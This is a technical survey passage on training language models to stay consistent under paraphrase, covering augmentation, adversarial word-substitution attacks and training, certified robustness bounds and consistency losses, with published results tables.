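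For retraining, Ribeiro and colleagues used the rules that at least 20 reviewers had accepted. There were sixteen such rules for sentiment and four for visual questions: one changes "What" to "Which" before a noun, one changes "color" to "colour", and two contract phrases such as "Who is" and "Where is". The team applied the rules to the training data, added the results to it and retrained each model. They then applied the same rules to validation examples that the model had answered correctly.

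| Task | Errors on rule-altered texts | Errors on ordinary validation texts |
|---|---|---|
| Visual questions, 4 rules | 12.6% → 1.4% | 44.4% → 45.7% |
| Sentiment, 16 rules | 12.6% → 3.4% | 22.1% → 21.3% |

The changes in ordinary error were no larger than Ribeiro and colleagues would expect from retraining with a different random seed.

To see how such rules can work, suppose "film" appears in 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, and "movie" in 40 positive and 60 negative ones. A classifier can lower its loss by treating "film" as slightly positive and "movie" as slightly negative. If we add a copy of every review with the two words swapped, each word appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so neither helps predict the label. The sentiment rules included both "movie" → "film" and "film" → "movie". This correction applies only to those two words, so the classifier may still treat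 "picture" as a sign of a good review.

The visual-question model had never seen a question beginning with "Which", because its original training questions all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". Augmentation supplied thousands of examples of a kind known to be missing, and the test measured performance on new examples of that kind. This is a good way to fix an already identified bug, but it provides little evidence about how a model handles rewordings that none of the rules cover.

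### Reworded reading-comprehension questions

Gan and Ng used their paraphraser on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. They tested BERT and two older recurrent models, DrQA and BiDAF, and scored them with F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

Gan and Ng built two sets of test questions. The mild set contains 1,062 of the generated paraphrases that had passed their human check. They wrote the 56 questions in the adversarial set by hand to exploit the models' tendency to find a passage sentence that shares words with the question and return a suitable name or date from nearby.

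One passage, for example, says that *Doctor Who* instalments "have been televised since 1963" and that filming for high-definition television started with a special in 2009. The model correctly answered 2009 when asked in what year the programme began being shown in HDTV. When Gan and Ng changed the question to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", it answered 1963.

Gan and Ng made a separate set of 25,000 training questions for each test. For the mild test, the paraphraser took its suggested words from the same paraphrase database used for the test questions. For the adversarial test, a program imitated the strategy behind the handwritten questions. It found names, dates or other items of the same type as the correct answer elsewhere in the passage, and gave the paraphraser phrases from the sentences around them. Gan and Ng added each set separately to the original training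 data and retrained all three models.

| Test and model | F1, original wording | F1, paraphrased, before | F1, paraphrased, after | Change in F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 88.62 | −0.12 |
| Mild, DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 75.00 | −0.52 |
| Mild, BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 75.94 | −0.36 |
| Adversarial, BERT | 89.31 | 63.18 | 73.85 | −0.51 |
| Adversarial, DrQA | 81.02 | 48.94 | 49.86 | −0.93 |
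| Adversarial, BiDAF | 81.55 | 38.30 | 47.49 | −1.27 |

On the mild test, retraining recovered about a third of the F1 that BERT had lost to rewording, and nearly three-quarters of BiDAF's loss. Both losses were small. After retraining, BERT gave 11 more exactly correct answers out of 1,062.

The adversarial gains look larger but were measured on only 56 questions. BERT went from 32 exactly correct answers to 39, BiDAF from 17 to 22, and DrQA from 22 to 23. DrQA's result could easily be noise, and it is unclear why the same data helped the other two models more. All three still did much worse on these questions than on the originals.

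The adversarial test is somewhat more demanding than a test generated by the same program as the training data, because people wrote its questions. But both the test and training questions were written the same way, by borrowing words from near a wrong answer. Gan and Ng did not report how models trained on the mild paraphrases did on the adversarial test, or the reverse, so their results don't show whether training on one kind of paraphrase helps with the other. F1 on ordinary questions fell slightly in every case.

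### Pretrained models

Researchers also hoped that augmentation would improve accuracy on ordinary text by showing models more varied language. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (Longpre, Wang and DuBois, 2020) tested this on BERT and two models with more pretraining, XLNet and RoBERTa, using six datasets and two general-purpose augmentation methods. The first was back-translation through German, which kept the candidate that differed most from the original. The second, Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), replaces words with synonyms and randomly inserts, deletes or swaps words, so some of its output isn't a paraphrase.

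The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, that the better of the two methods produced. The figures for the models without pretraining, a recurrent network (LSTM) and a convolutional network (CNN), come from an earlier study of EDA on a partly different group of datasets.

| Model | 500 training examples | Full training set (a few thousand examples) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | +0.9 |
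| CNN | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.03 |

Longpre and colleagues gave augmentation a small advantage, because the two augmentation methods together received twice as many tuning runs as training without augmentation. Even so, RoBERTa gained almost nothing at any training-set size. Much of BERT's average gain came from MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 2,000 MNLI examples, back-translation raised BERT's accuracy from 62.5% to 66.5% but slightly lowered the accuracy of XLNet and RoBERTa.

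Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies the variety that augmentation is meant to add. They looked at film reviews that RoBERTa could classify without augmentation but an LSTM could classify only with it. A set of 100 such reviews contained 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for random sets of the same size. Many of these rare words probably appeared in RoBERTa's pretraining data.

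Okimura, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance*, found much the same with 12 augmentation methods. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, an early generative language model, either on originals and rewrites together or on the rewrites first and then the originals, giving 48 combinations of method, model and training order. With the full training data, only one combination beat ordinary fine-tuning on average, and only by 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a tenth of the data, training on originals and rewrites together improved BERT's average score for 9 of the 12 methods but GPT-2's for none. Okimura and colleagues attribute the results to the effect of pretraining and to labels that were copied from the originals but are wrong for the rewrites, which do more harm when there is already plenty of correctly labelled data.

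Neither study measured flip rates, so neither contradicts the robustness gains that Gan and Ng found for BERT. But their results weaken the case for using augmentation by default, because generating and filtering paraphrases takes work and rarely makes a well-pretrained model more accurate.

### Fine-tuning recent language models

Researchers still fine-tune newer models on paraphrased questions with the original answers. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, took multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics and had two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each paraphrase every question. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both paraphrases with the answer options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama was right in all eight orders for exactly one or two of the three wordings.

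Choi's training method goes beyond copying the answer by prompting the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option is still correct, and then answer with a brief justification. To measure consistency, Choi calculates a model's accuracy on each of a question's three wordings, takes the standard deviation of those accuracies, and averages it over all questions. The published score, XParaCon, is −log₂ of that average, so a higher score means more consistency, and each extra point halves the average deviation. The table converts the scores back into average deviations in percentage points, so lower is better.

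| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
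| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, but the cause is uncertain. Choi tested the fine-tuned models with the prompt that asks for a paraphrase and the original models with an ordinary prompt, so the new prompt alone might explain some or all of the improvement. Llama also had unusually large room to improve, because Choi had chosen questions that it answered inconsistently. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate. The same two commercial models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing.

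Yu and colleagues did test on paraphrases from other generators. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B answered more questions correctly in every wording, but fewer correctly in at least one wording. On SimpleQuestions with DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, the share answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%, and the share answered correctly in some wordings but not others fell from 36.3% to 17.6%.

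The model came to answer most of those questions correctly in every wording, but some incorrectly in every wording. Average accuracy over individual paraphrases rose from 21.6% to 26.3%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became more consistent on facts it could already recall, and describe the experiment as preliminary.

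## Adversarial training on rewrites that fool the model

Data augmentation uses whatever rewrites a generator produces, and a model may already answer most of them correctly. Adversarial training searches for rewrites that the model gets wrong and trains on those. In early experiments, one round of adversarial training after ordinary training gave small gains or none. Repeating the search as the model changed worked much better, but could make training more than 200 times slower.

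### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training for image classifiers as a single optimization problem. The same formula works for text. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L for its loss, and S(x) for the set of permitted rewrites of x. Training then looks for

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

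The inner maximum is the highest loss on any permitted rewrite, and an attack tries to find the rewrite that produces it. Training performs the outer minimization by adjusting θ to lower that loss.

For example, suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to the correct label on the three permitted rewrites of a review. The losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.20. Data augmentation would lower their average, 0.51, whereas adversarial training trains only on the third rewrite, which has the highest loss. If training brings the highest of the three losses close to zero, the classifier gets all three rewrites right.

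This reasoning assumes that every rewrite in S(x) has the same correct label as x, but a search for errors tends to pick out rewrites that don't. In an example from *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021), TextFooler replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a favourable sentence from a film review. Training on the new sentence with the label "positive" teaches the model that "unconvincing" is praise.

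### Why text needs a search

An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can calculate the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would change as each pixel became lighter or darker. An attack on an image classifier takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the permitted range if it has left it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs on any one image ended with similar losses. Gradient steps therefore seem to approximate the inner maximum reliably for images.

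A program can calculate a gradient for the vector that represents "film", but words are discrete, so a small step from that vector usually leads to a point that doesn't represent any word. The nearest word is probably still "film", and a longer step may lead to a word that doesn't fit the sentence. Attacks on text therefore substitute real words and check the model's output after each substitution.

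They can't try every combination. If a text has N words and each word has M possible replacements, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 rewrites, as Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. For 20 words with five replacements each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion. Adversarial training for text has to make do with a partial search, and follows a loop:

1. Choose S(x), for example by listing permitted replacements for each word.
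2. Search S(x) for rewrites that the current model gets wrong.
3. Keep only those that pass an automatic check of meaning and grammar.
4. Give them the original labels, and train on them together with the original texts.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model.

Several early experiments stopped after the fourth step.

### A single round with TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which follows the usual procedure for synonym attacks and needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to the labels. To rank the words, it deletes each word w in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct label falls:

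I(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w).

A word's importance score gets an extra term if deleting the word changes the model's answer. TextFooler goes through the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones such as "the". For each word, it takes up to 50 candidate replacements with similar word vectors, keeps those with the same part of speech, and drops any that would lower the sentence's similarity to the original too much. If any remaining candidates change the model's answer, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

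In one unfavourable film review, TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and a recurrent network's prediction changed from negative to positive. On MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per sentence. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs like those in MNLI, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. Much of this success came from how TextFooler ranks words, since BERT still classified 68.3% of the MR sentences correctly when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order.

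In a preliminary adversarial training experiment, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training sets and collected the rewrites that fooled BERT. They added these to the original data, giving each rewrite the label of the text it came from, then retrained BERT and attacked the new model.

| | MR, before | MR, after | SNLI, before | SNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 8.3% |
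| Words that TextFooler changed | 16.7% | 21.0% | 18.5% | 20.1% |

The new model was harder to fool, but TextFooler still succeeded on most sentences. The test also favoured the model, because TextFooler had generated the rewrites it was trained on. Even a perfect classifier would probably score below 100%, since people's labels for the rewrites and the originals agreed only 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI.

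### A failure against a genetic algorithm

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had tried a similar experiment and found no benefit. Their attack uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps 60 altered copies of a text. In each round it picks pairs of copies, favouring those closest to fooling the model, and combines each pair into a new text by choosing each word at random from one of the two. It then replaces one more word with a near-synonym that moves the model further towards the wrong answer.

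On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, the attack fooled a recurrent network on 97% of the reviews the network had classified correctly. Volunteers labelled 100 of the rewritten reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a newer attack of this type, called GAversary.

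To test adversarial training, Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 rewrites that fooled their sentiment model, added them to its training set of 25,000 reviews, and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model classified nearly all of the 1,000 rewrites correctly, but it was no more robust on the test set. They attribute this to the variety of rewrites their attack can produce.

Another likely reason is that 1,000 rewrites made up less than 4% of the enlarged training set. Generating many more would have been slow, because a successful attack on a review took 43.5 seconds on average. At that rate, generating one rewrite for each training review would have taken about twelve and a half days on a single graphics processor.

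### Static and repeated adversarial training

Both experiments used static adversarial training, which attacks a fixed model and then trains a new one on the results. The stored rewrites target the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may have different ones. For example, if the old model treats "flick" as a sign of a bad review, the attack inserts "flick" into many favourable reviews, and the new model learns to ignore the word. If the new model is biased against "picture" instead, the stored rewrites won't correct that. Repeated adversarial training would quickly find the new bias, because it keeps attacking the current model during training.

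Ivgi and Berant compared the two approaches on SST, IMDB and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They used a synonym list with stricter filters than TextFooler's and let attacks change about a tenth of the words. They also designed an attack called BFF, which keeps a list of partly rewritten texts and works on whichever is closest to fooling the model. BFF can return to an earlier text if it stops making progress, whereas TextFooler never reconsiders a replacement.

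In the repeated version, half of each training batch consisted of new rewrites that BFF generated against the current model. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of texts for which neither BFF nor TextFooler found a wrong answer within 2,000 queries. The last column compares training time on IMDB with that of ordinary training.

| Training method | SST | IMDB | BoolQ | Time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
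| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| One random rewrite per text | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.5× |
| Twelve random rewrites per text | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 11.5× |
| Static, one BFF rewrite per text | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| Repeated, BFF | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

A BFF rewrite was more useful than a random one, but twelve random rewrites took far less computation to produce and worked about as well or better. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of running a computationally intensive attack only once is misguided. Repeating the attack during training produced clearly the most robust models on IMDB and BoolQ, and their accuracy on unaltered texts was about the same as with ordinary training or slightly higher.

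Repeated training also shows the model more rewrites in total, so the comparison with static training doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the rewrites up to date. But the number of rewrites is unlikely to explain the whole difference on IMDB, where increasing the random rewrites from eight to twelve per text didn't improve results further.

The small differences on SST also make sense if static training is weak mainly because it uses a limited set of rewrites. An average SST text had only about 28 permitted rewrites, compared with about 10⁶⁴ for an average IMDB review, so a few examples could cover many of the possible changes to an SST text.

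Yoo and Qi made repeated training faster with an attack called A2T. A2T ranks words by summing the absolute values of the loss gradient for each word's vector. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas TextFooler needs a separate query for every deleted word. A2T also uses a smaller model to check sentence similarity. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

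They first trained BERT normally for one pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, they attacked the current model until they had successful rewrites equal to 20% of the training set. This reduced A2T's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDB and from 20.9% to 13.2% on MR. Accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49%. The training also lowered the success rates of most other word-substitution attacks, though often by much less. On IMDB, generating more rewrites per pass did not make the model more robust.

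### Perturbing word vectors

Adversarial training becomes much faster if the attack changes the word vectors directly and never has to find real words. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, join the vectors of all the words in a text into one long vector s and add

r = −ε g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of log p(y | s) with respect to s.

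Because of the minus sign, the step makes the correct label less probable, and ε sets the step's length. The model could make a step of fixed length harmless by learning very long word vectors, so Miyato and colleagues rescale the vectors.

The step almost never produces the vectors of a real sentence, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words occupies only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. It also typically moves every word's vector slightly, whereas a real substitution moves a few vectors a long way. Miyato and colleagues therefore used their method to improve accuracy on ordinary text and did not present it as a defence against attacks. On IMDB, a version that also learned from unlabelled reviews reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random changes to the vectors helped less.

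*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several gradient steps to construct the attack on each example. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the model, and the same pass can also produce gradients for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over all the steps and applies them in one update, so every pass also helps train the model. It raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and a large RoBERTa model's score from 88.5 to 88.8.

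Zhu and colleagues also aimed for accuracy, but they argue that an attack on the vectors is strictly stronger than one on the text because it can make changes that no real word could produce. This is true only if the limit on the total change to the vectors is large enough to include the real substitutions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, varied this limit in FreeLB while training BERT on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. BERT's accuracy under attack by TextFooler was 30.5% with a limit of 0.01, the usual size, 36.1% with a limit of 0.1, and 45.8% with a limit of 1. Accuracy on the original articles stayed near 95%.

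Results with FreeLB's usual settings vary. Ivgi and Berant found that it raised BERT's robust accuracy on IMDB from 41.2% to 62.5%, while training took only 1.8 times as long. But in *Virtual Data Augmentation*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on three of four classification datasets, from 31.0% to 13.7% on IMDB. They argue that small gradient steps poorly represent replacing whole words. The two experiments also used different attack settings, which may explain some of the disagreement.

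### Certified training

Failing to find a mistake with an attack doesn't prove that none exists. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained models for which they could prove that no combination of listed word substitutions would change a correct answer. The median IMDB review had 10³¹ such combinations, so they calculated limits on the model's output instead of testing each one.

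Interval bound propagation starts with the permitted replacements for each word. If the first number in a word's vector is 0.2 for "film", 0.4 for "picture" and 0.5 for "movie", then that number must lie between 0.2 and 0.5 whichever of the three words appears. The program finds such an interval for every number in every word's vector, then uses these intervals to calculate intervals for the outputs of each layer of the network in turn.

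Suppose that part of a layer calculates 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible result combines the lowest a with the highest b, and the largest does the reverse:

2(0.2) − 3(0.3) + 1 = 0.5 and 2(0.5) − 3(0.1) + 1 = 1.7.

Finally, the program computes an interval for the model's score. If positive scores mean "favourable" and the whole interval is above zero, the model will classify the review as favourable after any combination of the listed substitutions.

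The intervals can be wider than necessary because they treat each number separately. If two interchangeable words have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), the sum of the two numbers is always 1, but the intervals allow anything from 0 to 2. This never produces a false guarantee, though it can prevent the program from certifying a model that is in fact robust. To make the intervals narrower, Jia and colleagues included them in training, by minimizing

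(1 − κ) L + κ U,

where L is the ordinary loss, U is the upper limit on the loss over all permitted rewrites, and κ sets the balance between them. They increased κ and the width of the intervals gradually, and each pass through the data took two to four times as long as usual.

The table shows their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The genetic attack can miss rewrites that fool the model, so the figure in the middle column is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. The guaranteed figure is a lower bound.

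| Training method | Accuracy under genetic attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Augmentation, four random rewrites per text | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered text, from 89% to 81% on reviews and, for a simpler model, from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The certified network fitted even its training data poorly, and making it larger did not help.

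A simpler way to get a guarantee is to give interchangeable words the same vector. But near-synonyms form chains, and the words at either end can have very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped all the words connected by such chains, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Interval bounds also work poorly for deep networks, because the extra width accumulates from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds become too loose to certify anything for BERT. It used a different method to certify 76.45% accuracy on IMDB, again only for word substitutions.

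A guarantee of this kind covers only the listed replacements, each in its original position. SCPN's rewrite of "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" moved the final phrase to the front, so it starts with "in" instead of "there". Since "in" is not a permitted replacement for "there", the rewrite lies outside S(x), and a model with a valid certificate for the original could still get it wrong. The certificate also doesn't cover added or deleted words, which Jia and colleagues left to future work.

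## Consistency losses between an input and its labelled paraphrase

A consistency loss compares a model's predictions on a text and its paraphrase with each other, whereas data augmentation and adversarial training compare each prediction only with the correct label. Researchers usually combine the consistency loss with the ordinary loss on the label, because a model trained for consistency alone can learn to give every text the same answer. This combination has often made models more consistent, but its advantage over plain augmentation varies a lot between experiments.

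### The combined loss

Let p be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to the original text, and q its probabilities for the paraphrase. If y is the correct answer to both, the loss for the pair is

L = −log p(y) − log q(y) + λ D(p, q).

The first two terms are the same as in data augmentation. D measures how much p and q differ, and the weight λ sets how much that difference counts.

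The third term is useful because models rarely fit their data well enough to give the correct answer a probability of 1 on both texts, which would make them consistent without it. Short of that, the first two terms can have the same sum whether a model does equally well on both texts or much better on one. Suppose one classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for a review and 0.50 for its paraphrase, while another gives it about 0.70 for both. The first two terms add up to about 0.7 for either classifier, but the third term is much larger for the first classifier.

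A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ_k p(k) log [p(k) / q(k)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers k. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q usually changes its value, so some researchers use a symmetric version that adds or averages the two directions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric. It compares each prediction with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

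JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m).

For example, suppose a classifier gives "positive" and "negative" probabilities of p = (0.9, 0.1) on a review and q = (0.6, 0.4) on its paraphrase. With natural logarithms,

KL(p, q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| KL(p, q) | 0.226 |
| KL(q, p) | 0.311 |
| Symmetric KL (average of the two) | 0.269 |
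| Jensen–Shannon | 0.063 |

The same λ therefore has a much weaker effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence than with KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), whereas KL has no upper limit. If q changed to (0.001, 0.999), KL(p, q) would rise to 5.9 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence only to 0.52. A few faulty paraphrases that reverse the meaning can thus dominate the loss with KL.

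The penalty can also compare the vectors that the network computes before it makes a prediction. If h(x) is the vector for text x at some layer, the penalty for x and its paraphrase x′ is the squared distance ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖². This is stricter than comparing predictions, because two different vectors can lead to the same prediction. The penalty also depends on the scale of the vectors. Halving all the vectors and doubling the weights of the next layer leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter.

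A model that writes text makes one prediction per word, so there are many pairs of distributions to compare. Fabbri, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation*, trained a model to summarize documents and their back-translations. At each word of the reference summary, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions given the original document and given its back-translation, then summed the divergences. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) instead averages each text's output probabilities over all positions before comparing them, which avoids matching individual words in a sentence and its paraphrase.

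### Stopping the gradient

Training can reduce KL(p, q) by moving q towards p, p towards q, or both. Often only q should move, because the original is a real text with a reliable label, while the paraphrase may contain errors. Developers can prevent the loss from moving p towards q by stopping the gradient through p. The training program then treats p as a fixed target when computing each parameter update, but recalculates it at the next step, so the target changes as the model learns.

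With p fixed, KL has the same gradient as cross-entropy, −Σ_k p(k) log q(k), which is the usual classification loss extended to a target that spreads its probability over several answers. To see this, split the logarithm in the definition of KL:

KL(p, q) = −Σ_k p(k) log q(k) − [−Σ_k p(k) log p(k)].

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.551 − 0.325 = 0.226. The part in square brackets doesn't depend on q, so changing q changes KL and the cross-entropy by the same amount. In effect, the model trains on the paraphrase with the label "90% positive, 10% negative".

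A consistency loss and label copying differ in how they change the model's score for "positive", the number that the model converts into a probability. For each text, gradient descent changes this score in proportion to the target probability minus the current probability.

| Correct label | Label copying, original | Label copying, paraphrase | Consistency with p fixed, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
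| Positive | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Negative | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

If the review is positive, both losses improve the prediction on the paraphrase. If it is negative, the classifier is wrong about both texts, and the consistency loss makes it more confident in the wrong answer on the paraphrase. With λ = 1, the loss on the copied label outweighs this effect, and the total push on the paraphrase's score for "positive" is −0.3. Without the stopped gradient, KL(p, q) would also push the original's score for "positive" down by about 0.16, whatever the correct label was.

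Gong, Wang and Liu (2020) report in *AlphaMatch*, a paper on image classification, that earlier methods stopped the gradient because it gave better results in practice. They suggest that this lets information pass from the original to the altered copy but not back, so the consistency term interferes less with learning from the labels, but they say a full theoretical explanation is an open question. They also point out that training towards a moving target doesn't minimize any fixed function, so it may never converge. In their experiments, one such method tended to lose accuracy during long training runs with few labelled images.

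### Collapse to a constant answer

A model can trivially minimise the consistency term alone by giving the same probabilities c to every text, since then p = q = c and D(p, q) = 0. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) makes the broader point that whether consistency training without labels helps or harms depends on what correlates with agreement between the outputs.

The label loss penalizes the constant solution. On a task with two equally common labels, the best constant predictor gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its label loss is 2 ln 2, or 1.39, per pair, and its divergence is zero. If a classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every original and 0.6 on every paraphrase, its label loss would be 0.62 per pair and its divergence term would be 0.226λ. The constant predictor would have the lower total loss only if λ were above about 3.4.

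Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, observed such a collapse with MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, counting only "yes" and "no" answers, the model's probability of "yes" was over 99.9% when the question was "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), but about 35% when it was "Is pleural fluid present?"

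They first fine-tuned the model using only a symmetric KL loss between its predictions on a question and a paraphrase, expecting it to settle on the correct answer to both. After one pass through the training data, it answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image contained, and its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%.

They then added the label loss for both wordings, weighted the two parts equally, and trained on 500 pairs of questions. They tested the model on 158 questions, half with the answer "yes". Their flip rate counts any change between "yes" and "no", including changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

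| Model | Flipped answers | Accuracy | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23 of 158 (14.6%) | 84.2% | 1.63 |
| Consistency and label loss | 7 of 158 (4.4%) | 82.3% | 0.33 |

The trained model answered "yes" to 76 questions and "no" to 82, so it had not learned to give the same answer to every question. The last column measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changed when the wording changed. A model could also reduce this figure by becoming less confident about everything, so the drop in flipped answers is better evidence of improvement.

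The model also improved on 250 questions about X-rays from a Spanish collection that it hadn't trained on. Flipped answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. But all the paraphrases came from the same benchmark, so this tests new images more than new kinds of rewording.

Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't report results for the label loss alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the consistency term. Their preliminary runs suggest that the term contributed something, since giving the label loss more weight reduced the gains in consistency. Giving the label loss less weight risked a partial collapse.

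### Facts in several wordings

A model can also be inconsistent before anyone fine-tunes it for a task. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT and similar models recall the same fact when the wording changes. They gave a large version of BERT three sentences with a blank for the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman. It correctly filled the blank with "Amsterdam" after "was born in", but chose "Madagascar" after "is native to" and "Luxembourg" in "is a ___-born person".

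To measure this, they built ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations. For example, "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y" both link a television series to its original network. They started with one existing pattern per relation and added correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, from Wikipedia and of their own. Two more experts then checked the patterns. In a separate check of 156 pairs, graduate students agreed 95.5% of the time that the patterns were paraphrases.

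Elazar and colleagues filled in X from a database of facts and asked each model to predict Y. They considered only plausible answers, so the answer to a question about a birthplace had to be a place. Consistency is the share of pairs of patterns for which the model predicts the same Y. A relation with nine patterns has 36 pairs for every fact. They measured consistency on the 31 relations with a single correct answer for each X.

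The most consistent of the seven models tested, the large BERT, gave the same answer to both paraphrases in only 61.1% of pairs, and its accuracy was 48.1%. RoBERTa models were less consistent than BERT models of the same size, even though RoBERTa usually does better on other tasks. Always choosing a relation's most common answer gives 100% consistency and 23.1% accuracy.

To improve consistency, they trained a smaller BERT further with a loss that compares every pair of patterns. If Q_n is the model's distribution over the candidate answers when it reads pattern n, the loss for one fact is

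L_c = Σ_{n<m} [KL(Q_n, Q_m) + KL(Q_m, Q_n)].

They added λL_c to BERT's original training loss, which trains it to predict hidden words, instead of to the label loss. They applied this word-prediction loss to sentences made from the same patterns.

They trained on only three relations: a work's original language, what something is named after, and a programme's original network. They used three others to choose the settings and the remaining 25 for testing. They avoided training on relations involving locations because many of the test relations involved them, and training on similar relations could have given away answers. The table shows average results on the 25 test relations.

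| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Facts right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Word prediction only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
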